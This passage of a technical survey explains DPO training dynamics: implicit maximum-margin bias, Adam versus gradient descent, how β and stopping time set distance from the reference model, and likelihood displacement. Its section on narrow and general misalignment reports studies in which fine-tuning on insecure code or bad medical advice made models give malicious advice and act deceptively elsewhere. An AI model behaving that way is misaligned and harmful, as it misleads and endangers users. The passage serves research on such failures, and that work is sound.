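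The theory implies that a minority of comparisons, the support vectors, determines the direction in which training moves the weights. To test this, Sasaki and Sato added up the gradient weight σ(−βΔ) that each of 1,000 comparisons received during training. After one pass through the data, the top tenth of comparisons accounted for about 11% of the total. After three passes, they accounted for 52% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In GPT-2 models, their share reached 40–44% only after a thousand passes. However, any training method that fits easy comparisons before hard ones would also produce this concentration. Sasaki and Sato did not solve the maximum-margin problem for these networks, so they could not check whether the weights had moved in the predicted direction.

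Sasaki and Sato also found that more than 90% of the entries in a typical DPO feature vector are close to zero, compared with 4–20% when a model learns to imitate the chosen response. Chosen and rejected responses often share many tokens, and the gradients for those tokens cancel. They argue that this sparsity should make DPO updates for different tasks interfere less with one another. Their measure of interference was 11 to 35 times lower for DPO than for imitation. However, the measure depends on the length of the feature vectors, and both β and the cancellation shorten DPO's vectors, so part of the reduction may be due to scale. When they merged models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, performance fell by about 0.03 with DPO and 0.11 with imitation.

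### How far to trust the linear approximation

Training approaches the maximum-margin direction as the weights grow without limit, but the linear approximation holds only near the start. A short run may stay where the approximation is good, but the comparisons still have almost equal weight in the gradient, so training roughly follows the unweighted sum of their feature vectors. A run long enough for the support vectors to dominate the gradient may have changed the features.

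Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues measured the error of the approximation in RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and they penalised distance from the starting weights. On a grammar task, the KL divergence between the real and linearised models' predictions was 0.21 without the penalty and 0.11 with the strongest one. The strongest penalty also cut accuracy from 80% to 75%. On a sentiment task, the divergence was 0.54 without the penalty, rose slightly under weak penalties, and fell to 0.32 under the strongest. So the approximation does not hold automatically, even in a small model on two-way classification, and a mild penalty does not reliably improve it.

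A linearised model of fine-tuning may be least reliable for predicting side effects. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse fine-tuning on a harmless task whose gradient is initially perpendicular to the directions in weight space that affect safety. They prove that curvature in the loss can still bend the training path into those directions. Movement along them then grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. A linearised model would predict no damage if every training example's features were perpendicular to the safety directions. The proof assumes that the starting model's safety behaviour is exactly optimal and that the task has the required curvature.

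Some results on maximum margins avoid linearisation. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lyu and Li on networks in which scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a fixed power of that constant. Any direction that gradient descent converges to in such a network satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, although it may not give the largest margin. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not have this scaling property exactly.

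### One comparison and two traits

Suppose a comparison rewards bad medical advice, and two weights affect the margin. One controls a narrow trait, giving bad medical advice, and has a feature of 1. The other controls a general trait, giving harmful answers to anything, and has a feature of 3. With β = 1 and weights n and g that both start at zero, the margin is

Δ = n + 3g.

The gradient of the DPO loss is always a multiple of (1, 3), so gradient descent moves three times as far along the general trait as along the narrow one. Because there is only one comparison, this is exactly the maximum-margin direction from the first step. The table shows three ways to reach a margin of 4.6, where the loss is 0.01. Its last column gives the margin on an unrelated question, where the narrow feature is 0 and the general feature is still 3.

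| Solution | Narrow weight | General weight | Norm | Margin on the unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.46 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| Sign update | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.63 | 3.45 |
| Narrow trait only | 4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | 0 |

All three solutions fit the comparison equally well, but the norm (the length of the weight vector) of the narrow solution is √10 ≈ 3.2 times that of the solution gradient descent finds. Gradient descent puts more weight on the general trait because the margin responds more strongly to that weight, whether or not the annotators cared about the trait. If the network represented the traits differently, with a feature value of 3 for the narrow trait and 1 for the general one, gradient descent would put more weight on the narrow trait.

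A finite target would not remove this bias. The gradient of the IPO loss is also a multiple of (1, 3), so training would move in the same direction but stop sooner. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) makes a similar point about shortcuts, which are features that fit the training labels but are not the intended basis for them. A linear network still relies on the shortcut when a penalty keeps its outputs small.

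### What changes under Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam and rarely with plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When gradients are steady, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so every weight moves by about the same amount, however large its gradient is. In the example, the narrow and general weights would then move equally. The general trait would still supply three quarters of the margin, compared with nine tenths under gradient descent.

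Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove a corresponding theorem for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. When Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, its weights approach a different maximum-margin solution, the one that does best on its worst example when the size of the largest single weight is fixed, rather than the length of the weight vector. In the example, this is the sign-update solution, whose largest weight is 1.15, compared with 1.38 for gradient descent. Adam also converges much faster. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, its error shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3), compared with 1/log t for gradient descent.

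Their theorem leaves out a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that practical versions of Adam add to prevent division by zero. Earlier work proved that with the constant included, Adam ends in the same direction as gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become much smaller than the constant. Zhang, Zou and Cao argue that few real runs last that long, and their simulations with the constant included matched their theorem. A practical run of Adam can therefore approach a different solution from the one proved for the limit.

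Batch size can also affect which solution Adam reaches. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, construct datasets on which Adam reaches gradient descent's direction when it processes one example at a time and the sign-update direction when it processes all the examples together. With single examples, Adam divides by an average of their squared gradients, which can be very different from the square of the average gradient. On other datasets, Adam with single examples can reach a direction different from both. Signum, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, reaches the sign-update direction at every batch size.

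These results weaken the link between the maximum-margin theorem and DPO in practice. Sasaki and Sato's proof assumes gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, and they do not name the optimiser they used in their experiments. A pure sign update would also undo much of the sparsity they describe, because it moves a weight with a nearly zero gradient as far as one with a large gradient.

The choice of optimiser appears to matter in full-sized networks, though the evidence does not show which direction training reaches. Qu, Huang and Horvath (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026) found that models pretrained with Adam did worse when fine-tuned with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with Adam, and that LoRA narrowed the gap. They attribute the gap to the optimisers' different implicit biases, which disrupt what the model has already learned, especially when updates are large.

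### Narrow and general misalignment

The two-trait example simplifies a real puzzle. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it with other harmful data, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible. A model that misbehaves only in the narrow domain would fit the training data in these experiments just as well as one that misbehaves everywhere, so why does training produce the general version?

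In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied this by forcing a model to learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other domains did not separate the two behaviors. General misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. It disappeared completely when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, but that model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

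Adding a KL penalty worked. While the model trained on the medical data, the penalty discouraged departures from the original chat model's responses to parallel questions in other domains, such as finance. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also appeared to be misaligned only on medical questions, but scaling up their learned weights brought the general misalignment back, so training had only suppressed it.

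Turner, Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector, which is a single vector added to the model's internal activations. To test efficiency, they rescaled each solution to a range of norms and measured its loss on the medical data. The general solution usually had its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow one, as in the two-trait example. Its lowest loss was also below the narrow solution's. To test stability, they added random noise perpendicular to the learned weights, and the narrow solution's loss rose more at every noise level. When they removed the KL penalty from the narrow models and continued training, the models became generally misaligned.

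The maximum-margin account predicts this reversal. In the example, when gradient descent resumes from the narrow-only solution, the model adds three units of the general trait for every unit of the narrow one. At a margin of 4.6, however, it starts moving at only a fiftieth of its original speed. The account does not explain why the general solution fits the medical data better, since all the solutions in the example can reach the same loss. Part of the difference may come from the experiment's design, because the narrow model had to satisfy the KL penalty as well as fit the data, and an extra constraint can raise the lowest achievable loss but cannot lower it.

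In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested another reason. A narrow model has to recognise when a question is medical, and the training loss penalises each failure heavily. Suppose a general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrow model that gives 95% of the bad answers a probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.001 has a higher average loss, 0.83, even though it does better on most questions. A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

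Efficiency here refers to distance in weights. The general solution's KL divergence from the original chat model was about twice the narrow solution's, even on medical questions. A small change in weights can therefore produce a large change in the policy. The RLHF objective penalises KL divergence, so the narrow solution would score higher on it if the two earned equal reward. On-policy training may also favour the narrow solution, because it is biased towards the starting model.

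Changing the learning rate during training does not seem enough to find the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules. None produced a model with clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, general misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The schedules varied only the step size, on one model and dataset, so a different optimiser might reach a different solution.

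### Rival explanations

Efficiency and stability do not explain why a general trait is so easy to reach. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, points to what the model learned in pretraining. It identifies an internal feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and shows that artificially activating this "toxic persona" makes the original model misaligned. This fits the two-trait example, with the persona as the trait that has the large feature. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, also argues that models misaligned by different datasets share an internal direction.

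Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject both ideas in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and explain the effect by similarity to the training data. Using the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Their evidence against a shared direction is stronger. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity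 between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

Li and colleagues' results count against a single general trait, but they are compatible with a linearised account of training. In this account, an update changes the answer to a new prompt to the extent that the prompt shares features with the training data, so the general feature could be large for some prompts and small for others. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap directly by comparing the gradients of secure and insecure code with those of a misaligned model's harmful answers to non-coding questions. An insecure example matched the harmful answers more closely than a secure one 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. These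 figures come from models that were already misaligned, whereas the linearised account depends on the gradients at the start of training.

Some of the disagreement may come from how misalignment is measured. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained this. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the standard score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, and treats the cause of the broad generalisation as an open question. These problems most directly affect figures such as the 40% of misaligned answers. Turner, Soligo and colleagues' comparisons of efficiency and noise are less affected,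 because they use training loss, which does not require a judge to decide which answers are harmful.

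## How β, learning rate and stopping time set the distance travelled

An optimiser's implicit bias affects the direction in which training moves a policy. The distance depends on β, the learning rate and the length of the run. Of these three, only β affects the exact solution, π*. Its margin is the difference between two rewards, divided by β, so halving β doubles every margin. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that in training a smaller β can instead keep the policy closer to the reference model, contrary to what many DPO users expect.

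### β as a gradient scale

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

−β σ(−βΔ).

The factor σ(−βΔ) is the weight described earlier, which falls from one half as the margin grows. The other factor, β, multiplies the gradient. At the start of training Δ = 0, so the gradient has size β/2, and dividing β by ten makes the first step of plain gradient descent ten times smaller. A smaller β therefore lets the margin grow larger before the gradient fades, but it also makes the steps towards that margin smaller.

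To combine the two effects, Kruzhilov supposes that training effectively stops once the gradient is smaller than some value τ. Nobody sets τ directly. It stands for everything that ends progress in practice, such as noise in the gradient, a decaying learning rate and the end of the run. Setting β σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, so the margin at which training stops is

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

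The formula applies when β is more than 2τ. For a smaller β, the gradient is below τ before the first step, so the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone.

When τ = 0.0006, the initial gradient at β = 0.001 is 0.0005, which is below τ, so the policy doesn't move. The stopping margin is 424 at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01, and 51 at β = 0.1. Margins can be this large because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens. The margin is largest, at 464, when β ≈ 4.6τ (about 0.0028). Above that value, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as in the exact solution, but below it the relationship reverses.

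The formula also determines the stopped policy's confidence. The policy's implicit reward predicts that the recorded winner beats the loser with probability σ(βΔ) = 1 − τ/β, which is 70% at β = 0.002, 94% at β = 0.01 and 99.4% at β = 0.1. This expression does not include the proportion of people who would actually prefer the winner.

The learning rate affects the result through τ. A higher learning rate lets a smaller gradient produce a useful step, so in Kruzhilov's model τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Raising the learning rate tenfold would lower τ to 0.00006, and the stopping margin at β = 0.001 would rise from zero to about 2,750.

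### The test on a 4-billion-parameter model

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, which has about 36,000 training comparisons, using LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each run made six passes through the data with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, and only β and the random seed varied between runs. The table compares the formula at τ = 0.0006 with measurements on held-out prompts.

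| β | Margin from the formula | Mean measured margin | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

As β increases, the KL divergence from the reference model rises and then falls. It is 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and lower at both 0.001 and 0.01. Kruzhilov used four or five seeds at each of these three settings, and the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.02, so chance cannot explain the pattern. The first logged gradients were proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

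The evidence for the stopping formula itself is weaker. Kruzhilov chose τ to match the position of the peak in these same runs. The measured margins are mostly about a third of the predicted ones, which Kruzhilov attributes to the formula describing a single idealised pair, whereas the measurements average over very different pairs. The policy also should not have moved at β = 0.001, which is in the dead zone, but its KL divergence reached 0.35 per token, about two thirds of the value at β = 0.01.

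Kruzhilov suggests that random variation in the updates could cause this movement. A simpler explanation is that the runs ended before the margins could grow. As long as βΔ is small, the gradient stays near β/2, and a run of fixed length raises the margin by an amount proportional to β. In Kruzhilov's logs, the gradient of the margin had an initial norm of about 250 and the learning rates of all the steps add up to about 0.91, so the predicted margin is ½ × 250² × 0.91 × β, or about 28,000β. This gives 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28.

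A run of fixed length produces a peak even without a threshold, because a large β makes the gradient shrink early and a small β makes the steps short. However, this calculation puts the peak at β ≈ 0.012, which is more than four times too high. It treats the gradient norm of the margin as constant, although Kruzhilov's estimates of it rose from about 250 to more than 350 during the first pass through the data. Neither account predicts the whole curve, but both predict that plain SGD moves the policy less when β is very small.

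### What Adam hides

Most DPO runs use Adam or its variant AdamW, and these largely remove the effect. The factor β multiplies both parts of the ratio that sets Adam's step, so it cancels, except for the small constant ε in the denominator. If m and v are the running averages of the gradient and of its square, both computed without the factor β, and η is the learning rate, each weight changes by

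−η m / (√v + ε/β).

The value of β affects the size of the step only when ε/β is comparable with √v. Kruzhilov estimates that, with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the step early in training falls to half its normal size at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a Qwen model and β ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, which has a different architecture. These thresholds fall by a factor of ten or more as training proceeds. Developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.2, at least 900 times higher. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, policies with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference model, while a policy with β = 0.001 learned normally.

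The dead zone is therefore mainly a problem for SGD and for unusually small values of β. Under Adam at ordinary values, lowering β doesn't shorten the steps, and it lets the margins grow further before the gradient fades, so the policy should move further, as the exact solution suggests. But the learning rate limits the distance more directly than it does under SGD. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight can end up much further from its starting value than the sum of the learning rates over the run.

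### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A margin Δ of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has changed the log-ratio of the two responses by twice as much. Comparing losses at different values of β therefore doesn't show which policy has moved further.

Kruzhilov trained such a pair of policies with SGD on UltraFeedback. One had β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other had twice the β and half the learning rate. The policy with the larger β initially had the lower loss, but its gradients shrank sooner and the other caught up. After six passes through the data, their held-out losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their KL divergences from the reference model were 0.81 and 0.28 per token. The policy closer to the reference model did better on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-corrected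 win rate of 62% against 49%. These figures are averages over four seeds. On HH-RLHF, an older and noisier dataset, the losses of a similar pair differed by more, up to 0.03, and their KL divergences still differed by a factor of two to three.

Kruzhilov's proposed remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β) log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

Neither change affects which policy minimises the loss. The gradient becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at size one half for every β. The stopping margin becomes (1/β) log(1/τ − 1), which falls as β rises. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, and each comparison pushes its margin up with a constant force.

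Under SGD, the new loss is equivalent to the old one with the learning rate divided by β, so a developer who tunes the learning rate well should get the same model from either. Using eight seeds, Kruzhilov found no significant difference between the two losses on AlpacaEval 2 or on a test of instruction following, and does not claim that the new loss gives better models. The advantage of the new loss is that changing β no longer changes the initial step size. It also distinguishes policies that the old loss does not. In a shorter version of the UltraFeedback experiment, the two final training losses were −17.5 and −9.0.

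The problem is different in IPO, the method with a finite target margin. The gradient of its loss is −1/β at the start of training, so lowering β makes the first SGD step larger.

### Learning rates in practice

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much the choice of learning rate and β matters under AdamW. They used DPO to train five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for one pass through about 259,000 preference comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, a rating computed from pairwise wins, which means the better model wins about 85% of head-to-head comparisons. The best setting raised the starting model's rating by 176 points, while the worst settings lowered it. They ran each setting with only one training seed, so small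 differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance, but a gap of 295 points is unlikely to be.

The held-out DPO loss was a poor guide to the best setting. On average over the five models, the setting with the lowest loss had a benchmark score about halfway between the best and the worst. Kruzhilov's point about β explains only part of this. When Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates at a fixed β, the rank correlation between low loss and good benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the model sizes.

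Good settings also transferred badly between models. The best learning rate tended to fall as model size increased, although it rose between the two smallest models. Mahadik and colleagues used conversational quality to rank the nine settings that all the models shared. The rankings for the two smallest models were negatively correlated with those for the three largest. Short runs of the target model were more informative, since the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.90 with the final ranking.

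Changing the dataset also had a large effect. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best of the nine shared settings on the original dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback runs were also shorter, at 469 steps instead of about 2,031, which may explain part of the reversal that Mahadik and colleagues treat as sensitivity to the data. These runs did best with learning rates at the top of the tested range, as expected if a shorter run needs larger steps to cover the same distance. With their schedule, the learning rate summed over all steps is almost the same for a peak of 4 × 10⁻⁶ over 469 steps as for 1 × 10⁻⁶ over 2,031. Runs of equal length on both datasets would show how much of the reversal comes from the data.

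### Early stopping as a penalty

If the policy is still changing when training stops, the stopping time limits its distance from the reference model, much as an explicit penalty would. The similarity is clearest in linear regression because early stopping and the penalty both have exact solutions.

Suppose a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, its weights start at zero, and gradient descent with very small steps minimises the squared error. The features can be combined into uncorrelated directions, each with its own variance λ in the data. Along each direction, the gradient is λ times the distance still to go, so the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. After time t (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the fraction learned is

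1 − exp(−λt).

Ridge regression instead finds the exact minimum of the squared error plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. If the coefficient of the penalty is 1/t, the fraction learned is

λ/(λ + 1/t).

The table compares the two at t = 10. Its last column shows a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 on the change in the model's predictions.

| Variance of the direction | Early stopping | Ridge | KL penalty |
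|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Early stopping and ridge both learn the high-variance directions almost completely and leave the low-variance ones near zero. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that no ridge coefficient makes the two agree in every direction. But with the coefficient set to 1/t, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, for any stopping time t and any features. If both methods use their best settings and the true weights have no preferred direction, early stopping's average error is at most 1.22 times ridge's.

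Ali and colleagues also prove that stopping at time t gives the exact solution of a regression problem in which each direction has its own penalty, λ/(exp(λt) − 1), where λ is the variance along that direction. At t = 10, the penalty is 0.095 for a variance of 0.01 and 0.00005 for a variance of 1. Early stopping therefore has little effect along high-variance directions but limits learning along low-variance ones.

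A KL penalty behaves differently because it depends on the change in predictions rather than the change in weights. If the predictions have Gaussian noise with variance 1, the KL divergence between two models is half the squared difference between their predictions. Moving along a high-variance direction improves the fit more but also changes the predictions more, in the same proportion. The variance therefore cancels, and a KL penalty with coefficient c reduces the fraction learned to 1/(1 + c) in every direction. The choice of penalty would also matter in the medical-advice experiment of Turner, Soligo and colleagues, where a limit on distance in weights would favour the generally misaligned solution and a limit on KL divergence would favour the narrow one.

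Stopping a DPO run early differs from applying a KL penalty in two other ways. A KL penalty directly penalises a rise in the probability of responses outside the comparison data, while early stopping limits such changes only by limiting all learning. Training on a penalised objective can also settle at an optimum, whereas the margins in a DPO run may keep growing. For a single pair with a constant gradient norm, the margin eventually grows like (log t)/β, so each doubling of the training time adds about 0.69/β.

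Because growth slows in this way, a difference in stopping time should matter most early in a run. In the UltraFeedback run with β = 0.01, the KL divergence per token reached 0.47 after half a pass through the data and took another five and a half passes to reach 0.81. The learning-rate schedule caused part of the slowdown by reducing the steps towards zero. Whether stopping earlier would have given a better model depends on how well the proxy reward matches what people want.

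### Which preferences training learns first

Natural data often have a few high-variance directions and many low-variance ones. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) analyses regression in which the variances follow a power law, as they do in much language and image data. The model learns higher-variance directions faster. If learning time is inversely proportional to variance and the variances fall as 1/i², the tenth direction takes 100 times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth takes 10,000 times as long. So whenever training stops, many low-variance directions are still almost unlearned.

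*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) finds a similar ordering among preferences. Im and Li used DPO to train Llama-2-7B to adopt personas, such as agreeableness or belief in a particular moral theory. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of a set of statements. The chosen response was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest. They define a persona's distinguishability as the distance between the average internal representations of its "Yes" and "No" statements. If the network already represents the two groups very differently, a small change in its weights is enough to separate the answers.

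When training changes only the network's last layer, the distance that the weights can move in a given number of steps has a proven upper limit proportional to distinguishability. If the statements within each group are similar enough, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" also improves at a guaranteed minimum rate proportional to distinguishability, for a limited number of steps. The minimum rate is more useful for predicting the order of learning, since the upper limit alone would not show that distinguishable personas are learned quickly.

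If one run teaches several personas, they share the same updates. Let bᵢ be the vector from the average "No" representation to the average "Yes" representation for persona i. The first DPO update is proportional to the average of these vectors, b̄, and it improves persona i in proportion to the dot product b̄·bᵢ. Suppose two personas have perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 1. Their dot products with b̄ are 4.5 and 0.5, so the first persona initially improves nine times as fast, although its average "Yes" and "No" representations are only three times as far apart. If the angle between the vectors were 120 degrees, the second dot product would be −0.25, and the first update would make the second persona worse.

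The more distinguishable persona's lead shrinks as its gradients get smaller. The table shows the two perpendicular personas over time at β = 1, in a simplified model where every statement lies at its group's average. Time is in arbitrary units, and the percentages are the probabilities that the policy's implicit reward gives to the annotators' choices.

| Training time | Margin, persona with length 3 | Margin, persona with length 1 | Implied probabilities |
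|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 51% and 50% |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.44 | 89% and 61% |
| 100 | 6.80 | 4.57 | 99.9% and 99.0% |

If training stops at time 1, the model has learned one preference well and the other hardly at all, even though the data support both equally. Continuing to time 100 mostly closes the gap in probability. With a larger β, the gradients of the learned persona fade at a smaller margin, so the remaining gradient shifts towards the other persona sooner.

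Im and Li observed the predicted order when they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B with AdamW for one pass through the data. Among five personas, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable, "subscribes to Buddhism", and slowest for the least distinguishable, "subscribes to average utilitarianism". They also trained pairs of personas together. The losses fell together when b̄ was nearly balanced between the two personas, but when b̄ strongly favoured one, its loss fell much faster than the other's. Mistral-7B gave similar results. However, these tasks have one-word answers, and how to measure a preference's distinguishability is less clear in a dataset of long responses.

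The order in which a model learns preferences depends on how the pretrained network represents the statements, not on how much people care about each preference. A short run could therefore end with an important preference mostly unlearned if it depends on a subtle distinction. DPO also moved the representations of the "Yes" and "No" statements further apart. When Im and Li then reversed the labels, the DPO-trained model learned the opposite preferences faster than the original model did.

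## How response probabilities move during DPO training

The margin can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the chosen response's probability halves while the rejected response's falls to a tenth, the margin grows by log 5, or about 1.6. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the training loss also falls. If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. They call the displacement benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

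Displacement, in which chosen responses become less likely during training, is still common. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise online posts and tracked the probability of every chosen response over four passes through the data. Of the responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each later pass.

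### What the exact optimum does

DPO training should lower the probability of some chosen responses. The formula for π* gives log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = (r(y) − β log Z)/β, so the optimum raises the probability of every response whose reward exceeds β log Z and lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below it. In the running example at β = 1, this threshold is 0.77, so B and C become more likely and A becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, the threshold is 1.77, and the probability of B falls from 0.30 to about 0.0001 because C has a higher reward, even though 73% of annotators prefer B to A.

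*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO must lower the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO starts, so those responses resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from the reference model is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for every policy other than the reference model. At the optimum in the example with β = 1, the average log-probability falls by 0.27. The argument is exact only if the chosen responses have the same distribution as the reference model's samples. If they are much better than its typical response, their average log-probability can rise.

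The optimum never produces catastrophic displacement, in which probability moves from good responses to bad ones. Every response that gains probability at the optimum has a higher reward than every response that loses it, with β log Z as the threshold between them. When a trained model does show catastrophic displacement, the cause must be the data, the network or the optimisation.

### One gradient step

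Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the network's weights. A small DPO step on one comparison moves the weights in the direction s_w − s_l. The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

chosen: ‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l

rejected: s_w·s_l − ‖s_l‖².

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both derive these expressions. The term ‖s_w‖² comes from pushing the chosen response up, and s_w·s_l is how much pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one. Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is 1.6, so the chosen response changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4. Both fall, but the margin between them grows by 1.8. In general, the margin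 grows by ‖s_w − s_l‖², which is never negative.

Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small gradient step on the DPO loss can lower the chosen response's probability only if s_l is longer than s_w and points in a similar direction. Chen and colleagues found that the cosine between the two gradients is usually positive in fine-tuning. When Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the predicted change in the chosen response's probability was positive at first and later turned negative, and the probability itself rose and then fell.

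If every response had its own logit, a single comparison could not cause displacement. The step would raise the chosen response's logit and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and the chosen response's log-probability would rise in proportion to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is always positive. But in a network, responses share weights. Suppose training can change only one number, h, which adds h to the logit of "Yes", −h to that of "No" and −2h to that of "Never", as if "Never" were a more emphatic "No". If annotators prefer "No" to "Never", DPO can increase the margin only by raising h. If the three words start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, raising h from 0 to 2 changes them to 0.86, 0.13 and 0.001, so training on a preference for "No" over "Never" makes "Yes" the most likely answer.

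Jian and colleagues also claim that the gap between the chosen and rejected probabilities cannot shrink in a step. This is true of the log-probabilities but not of the probabilities themselves. In this example, the gap between "No" and "Never" shrinks from the first step and falls from 0.80 to 0.13 by the time h reaches 2.

In 2024, Razin and colleagues also saw the preferred answer's probability fall in language models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

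| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
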